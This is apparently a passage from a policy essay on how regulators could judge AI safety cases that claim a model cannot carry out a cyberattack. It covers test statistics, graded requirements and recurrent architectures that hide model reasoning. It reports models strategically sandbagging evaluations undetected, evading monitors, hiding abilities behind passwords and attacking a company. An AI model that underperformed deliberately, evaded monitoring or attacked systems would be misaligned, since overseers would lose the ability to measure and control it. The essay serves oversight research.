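Sandbagging can limit the ratio. If there is a 10% chance that an able model would deliberately underperform without anyone noticing, then an able model would fail at least 10% of the time, so a failure can multiply the odds that the model lacks the ability by at most 10. This is a practical concern, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could strategically underperform without being detected. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade its monitors, so the finding doesn't show that Astra does this unprompted.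 But it does mean evaluators can't rule out sandbagging in such a model just by reading its chain of thought.

How high the odds need to be depends on the harm. Suppose that if a model had the ability, there would be a 10% chance each year of somebody using it to cause a disaster, and that the regulator will accept a 0.1% chance. The developer then has to show with 99% confidence that the model lacks the ability. If the odds start out even, a single test with a ratio of 20 isn't enough, but adding a second test with a ratio of 5 would be, provided the two tests don't share a weakness.

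### Confidence in the whole argument

A safety case contains many claims besides its test results, and small doubts about each can add up. Barrett, Fox and colleagues examined this problem using Assurance 2.0, the method that the outside reviewers applied to Google DeepMind's case. Under this method, the developer builds a logically valid argument from the evidence, searches for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong), and then decides whether the remaining doubts are acceptable.

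They tried it on a fragment of the cyber template, which they had expanded for the purpose. The claim is that the developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. It depends on seven components, including the quality of the monitoring and whether executives would follow the emergency plan. If the components are independent and all of them are necessary, the confidence in the claim is the product of the confidence in each. Reaching 95% overall therefore requires

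*p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* ≈ 99.3%

for every component. Barrett, Fox and colleagues doubt that anyone could achieve this for claims about the future, and the fragment is only a small part of a full case.

On this arithmetic, a developer can weaken a good case by making it depend on the pattern-matching claim. If a case has 95% confidence and the developer adds a necessary premise that is 70% likely to be true, confidence falls to 67%. Offering the claim as a separate, alternative argument doesn't lower confidence, but it adds little. The earlier pattern-matching argument, which gave its conclusion 18% support, would raise confidence only from 95% to about 96%, even if its weaknesses were independent of those in the main case.

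There are good reasons not to take such totals too literally. Because the probabilities are multiplied, each doubt a developer writes down lowers the score, so a careful developer can score worse than a careless one who leaves doubts out. The probabilities are also hard to obtain. Barrett, Fox and colleagues had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini play experts and revise their estimates over several rounds. The copies did well on 100 forecasting questions, but agreement among copies of one model is weak evidence that they are right about a safety case. In an earlier study of 19 safety practitioners that the paper cites, 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and one viewed them positively. Even Assurance 2.0's creators recommend using the totals mainly for comparison, such as finding the weakest part of an argument.

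A regulator could therefore set numerical limits for what evaluators can measure, such as a success rate, and ask for reasoned judgments about the rest. It should still reject a safety case with one badly supported premise, however strong the other parts are.

### Requirements graded by severity

The standard could distinguish three levels of harm. Limited harm means no deaths and only losses from which the victims could recover. Severe harm means more than $1 billion in losses or more than 100 deaths in one incident, two of the thresholds that the reviewers of Google DeepMind's case used. Serious harm is everything in between.

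| Requirement | Limited harm | Serious harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refutable claim | The developer names the task, the conditions and a score that would refute the claim | The developer also fixes these before testing | Outside experts also help choose the tasks |
| Linking premise | The developer writes it out | Evidence supports it for each likely method of attack | Outside experts also search for methods that avoid the missing ability |
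| Success rate, at 95% confidence | Below 10% (30 attempts, no success) | Below 1% (300 attempts, no success) | Below 0.05% (6,000 attempts, no success) |
| Capability curve | The token budget matches a typical attacker's | The last doubling of the budget adds less than 1 percentage point | The curve also stays flat when evaluators divide the tokens differently |
| Scaffolds | Widely used agent software | The best published scaffold for similar tasks | A scaffold that specialists build for the task |
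| Fine-tuning | Needed if outsiders can fine-tune the model | Training on proxy tasks with good demonstrations | Reinforcement learning too, and a check that the team can recover a hidden ability |
| Safety margin | The limit on the success rate is enough | The model also fails somewhat easier tasks | The model fails much easier tasks even after fine-tuning |
| Outside review | Staff who didn't write the case review it | Outsiders read the case and the failed attempts | Outsiders also repeat the main tests |
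| Expiry | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |

*Declare and Justify* (2024) supports the requirements for the claim and the linking premise. In it, Barnett and Thiergart argue that regulators should make developers identify and justify all the assumptions behind their evaluations, and that development should stop if a developer can't justify them. This section's standard is milder, since a developer whose inability case fails can still try to show that its safeguards are strong enough.

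A capability curve is informative only if the model sometimes succeeds. A score of zero at every token budget could mean that the model can't do the task or that every budget was too small. In that case, the evaluator should plot the curve for an easier version of the task, on which the model sometimes succeeds, and check that extra tokens eventually stop improving its score.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues explain the need for outside review by comparing the developer to a defence lawyer, whose bias does little harm as long as a prosecutor argues the other side. They cite a missile defence system in which outside reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch. One person involved said the reviewers found it because they had a different mindset and weren't trying to confirm that the system was safe.

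An expiry date works only if the developer can withdraw the model. For a downloadable model, the safety margin has to cover improvements for as long as people are likely to use it.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, in a 2026 paper on understanding, propose also testing the person who approves the safety case. Decision-makers would have to show that they can explain the argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it, and would have to list what they don't understand. An executive who knows only that the model "merely pattern-matches" could not predict which new result should reverse the decision. The researchers have designed tests of this kind but haven't yet given them to anyone.

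### When to retest early

Some events should reopen a case before it expires. They include further training, a much better published scaffold, a large fall in token prices, the release of another model that can do a stage of the attack that this one can't, and theft of the model's weights. Theft matters because, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, evaluators can outdo attackers partly by fine-tuning the model and removing its safeguards, and a thief can do both.

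A change in a model's architecture can also invalidate a premise about how models work. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth (also called a looped transformer) in Astra, which made the model reveal less of its thinking.

An ordinary language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each token it writes, which limits how much step-by-step computation it can do before writing anything down. A developer might argue that any long plan would therefore have to appear in the model's written reasoning, and that evaluators have read that reasoning and found no such plan.

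A model with recurrent depth runs some of its layers repeatedly before it writes a token. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) explain that this allows it to do "arbitrarily many computations" first. They trained a model with 3.5 billion parameters that did better on reasoning tests when it ran the loop up to 50 times. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), it then used as much computation as a model with 50 billion parameters. Changing one setting can make such a model more capable without retraining, so a developer who had tested it with four loops could not assume that the results held for 50. The extra loops take time and memory, which limits how many anyone would use.

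Astra may make only modest use of recurrence. Hashim (2026) reports in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, put Astra's computational depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's and did not deny that it uses recurrence. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* also concludes that OpenAI has probably limited the number of loops. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka thinks the reaction was overblown, because looping only reuses layers. For example, Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 layers twice, so it is roughly like a 44-layer model.

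Others worry more about the precedent. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, describes fears that other companies will copy the technique and take it further, until people can't follow their models' reasoning at all. Evaluators would lose a useful tool. After several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face in July, reading their chains of thought was one of the few ways to reconstruct what had happened.

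A regulator could turn this concern into a trigger by measuring how much computation a model can do without writing readable text. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* gives an approximate formula for an ordinary model:

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ *h*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *s*⌉ + 17)

Here *h* is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, *s* is the number of tokens the model is handling, and the brackets mean rounding up. A model with 60 layers, an *h* of 8,192 and an *s* of 131,072 has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Running all the layers twice doubles this to 10,320, and running them ten times gives 51,600. Redwood Research says that no openly available model that reasons in text exceeds a depth of 17,000, and that even a doubling would equal years of growth under the usual approach.

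The measure is practical because a developer can calculate it before training begins. A rule might require a new safety case whenever the depth doubles. But if Pachocki's figure is a fair guide, Astra might not have triggered such a rule, and OpenAI still found the model harder to monitor than its predecessor. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) attributes this partly to better initial training, which has made models "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning". So evaluators should also measure how well each new model does when it isn't allowed to write out its reasoning, and reopen the safety case if that score jumps.

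This shows that a premise about what language models can't do may depend on a design choice that the developer can change without announcing it, though it doesn't settle whether Astra reasons or pattern-matches.

### An imaginary cyber case that fails

Suppose a developer plans to offer a large model online. The developer's safety case concludes that the model can't help a non-expert shut down a region's water supply, because it merely pattern-matches. The evidence is a 20-point drop in accuracy on reworded mathematics problems and 10 failed attempts at a simulated attack, each using ordinary agent software and 2 million tokens. The harm could be severe, so the strictest requirements apply.

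The claim can't be refuted, because the developer hasn't named a result that would count against it. The linking premise is also unsupported, because the mathematics results provide almost no evidence about whether this model can adapt published methods of attacking utilities.

The simulated attacks are more relevant, but 10 failures are compatible with a success rate of 26%. At that rate, an attacker who made another 10 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The transcripts also show that seven of the attempts stopped when the model ran out of tokens. A capable model might well have failed in the same way, so the results barely change the odds that the model can't carry out the attack. The developer hasn't tried fine-tuning, tested easier tasks or set an expiry date.

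The regulator should reject this case without having to prove that the model is dangerous. Suppose the developer reruns the test with 50 million tokens and the model completes two of 10 attacks. The claim of inability is then false for this simulation, and the developer needs a different kind of safety case, such as one that relies on safeguards. If the model instead fails again, the developer still has to meet the other requirements.

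### An imaginary cyber case that passes

Another developer offers a small model for drafting customer emails and considers the same attack. The safety case covers water companies that keep their office computers on a separate network from the computers that control the pumps. The developer claims that the model can't get from one network to the other, and that a non-expert couldn't do so without the model. The claim is false if the model succeeds even once in 6,000 attempts.

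Engineers confirm that an attacker has to cross between the networks, but an outside reviewer notices that some contractors can log in to the control network from home. This is a defeater, since an attacker who stole a contractor's password would not need to cross between them. The developer adds the contractor route to the case and tests it separately.

Specialists build a scaffold for each route. They fine-tune the model on 5,000 expert demonstrations of similar tasks, then use reinforcement learning on easier versions. To check their methods, a separate team hides a simpler hacking skill behind a password in ten copies of the model, and the specialists recover it in all ten.

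The evaluators then run the fine-tuned model 6,000 times on each route, starting at the hard stage and using a different, automatically generated network each time. It never succeeds. On a much easier version with most of the security removed, it succeeds 4% of the time, and it does no better when they double the token budget twice or divide the tokens among more attempts. The safety margin comes from the model's inability to do even this easier task reliably. An outside group repeats the tests and gets similar results.

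Before the tests, the reviewers thought the odds were 4 to 1 that the model lacked the ability, because it was much weaker than other models that had failed. They now judge that an able model would have had at most a 2% chance of producing these results, which gives a likelihood ratio of 50. The odds rise to 200 to 1, or 99.5% confidence, above the 99% the regulator wanted in the earlier example.

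Approval of the safety case lasts three months, but ends sooner if someone publishes a much better hacking scaffold or the developer adds a looped architecture. The developer may believe that the model merely pattern-matches, and may be right, but the argument doesn't depend on this.

Testing this model was also fairly cheap. If each attempt costs 10 cents, all 12,000 together cost $1,200, and the developer's main expense is the specialists' time.

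### Whether evaluations can support such a standard

Barnett and Thiergart would object to an upper limit. They argue that evaluations can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has found the model's best performance. A model that is weak at every part of a task might also pick up what it lacks from information in its prompt, without any training. They also distrust warning signs, because a dangerous ability might appear at the same time as the easier ability that evaluators were watching for.

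Barnett and Thiergart make a partial exception for misuse, because evaluators need to find only what human attackers could bring out. The evidence can be good enough if the evaluators are better at elicitation than the attackers. The standard sets this kind of limit, for a particular attacker over a particular period. Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluations fall well short even of this, and they doubt that evaluators could match a state's skill at elicitation. A regulator that accepted their view could still use the standard for amateurs and ordinary criminals, but it shouldn't accept an inability case that covers state attackers unless the model fails by a very large margin.

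Their objection is much harder to answer when the danger is a misaligned model acting by itself, because the model might use its own abilities better than any evaluator can. Fine-tuning can't fully solve this, since people can't train a model on examples of attacks that nobody has thought of. Passing the standard would therefore be weaker evidence that a model can't scheme than that a non-expert can't misuse it.

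Ryan Greenblatt, first author on the password experiment, doubts that companies will make safety cases strong enough to show that their AI has a very low chance of causing an existential catastrophe, perhaps below 0.25% over the company's lifetime. If a company builds AI that outperforms top human experts within about four years, he puts its chance of producing such a case at less than 20%. The company would need to protect the model's weights against the most capable states and find strong evidence that the model isn't scheming. Greenblatt also expects companies to carry on without a case, because pausing long enough to produce one would ruin them commercially. He thinks a more responsible company should carry on in many circumstances, since it could use its AI to reduce the risks from others.

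These doubts mainly apply to models for which nobody could plausibly make an inability case. A developer with a weaker model has an easier task, as the email example suggests. But Greenblatt's point about incentives applies to weaker models too. If a company would release its model whatever the tests showed, a demanding standard would only produce paperwork. OpenAI did pause some work on Astra in August, when it couldn't rule out a critical hacking ability, but it released the model in September with extra safeguards. Pachocki wants "widely mandated safety bars" that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. These would at least stop a cautious company from losing out to a careless one.

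Greenblatt also prefers research that could produce clear evidence of danger over tests that matter only if they show safety. The tests in this standard can produce evidence of either danger or safety. One successful attack on a simulated water company would be hard for either the developer or the regulator to dismiss.

### The cost for low-risk models

A developer with a harmless model could object that all this is too expensive. Running a large model 6,000 times might cost half a million dollars, and the outside review of Google DeepMind's case took about four person-months even though the reviewers ran no tests. A small company might drop a useful product rather than pay for this work.

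Barrett, Fox and colleagues accept that lower-risk systems need less confidence and less work, which is the reason for grading the requirements. A regulator could also begin with a simple screening test. If a model fails exercises that a beginner can solve, even with good tools and plenty of tokens, the developer could skip the specialist scaffolds and the larger samples. The EU Code's comparison with a safe reference model serves a similar purpose. The screening has to use measured results, however, because otherwise a developer could skip the tests by making the unchecked claim that its model merely pattern-matches.

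A rule that allows no successes can also reject acceptable models. A model with a true success rate of 0.01%, well below the limit of 0.05%, still has about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once in 6,000 attempts. The regulator could instead accept one success in about 9,500 attempts, which supports the same limit at 95% confidence. The developer would have to choose between the two rules before testing, because otherwise it could fail the first rule and then switch to the second.
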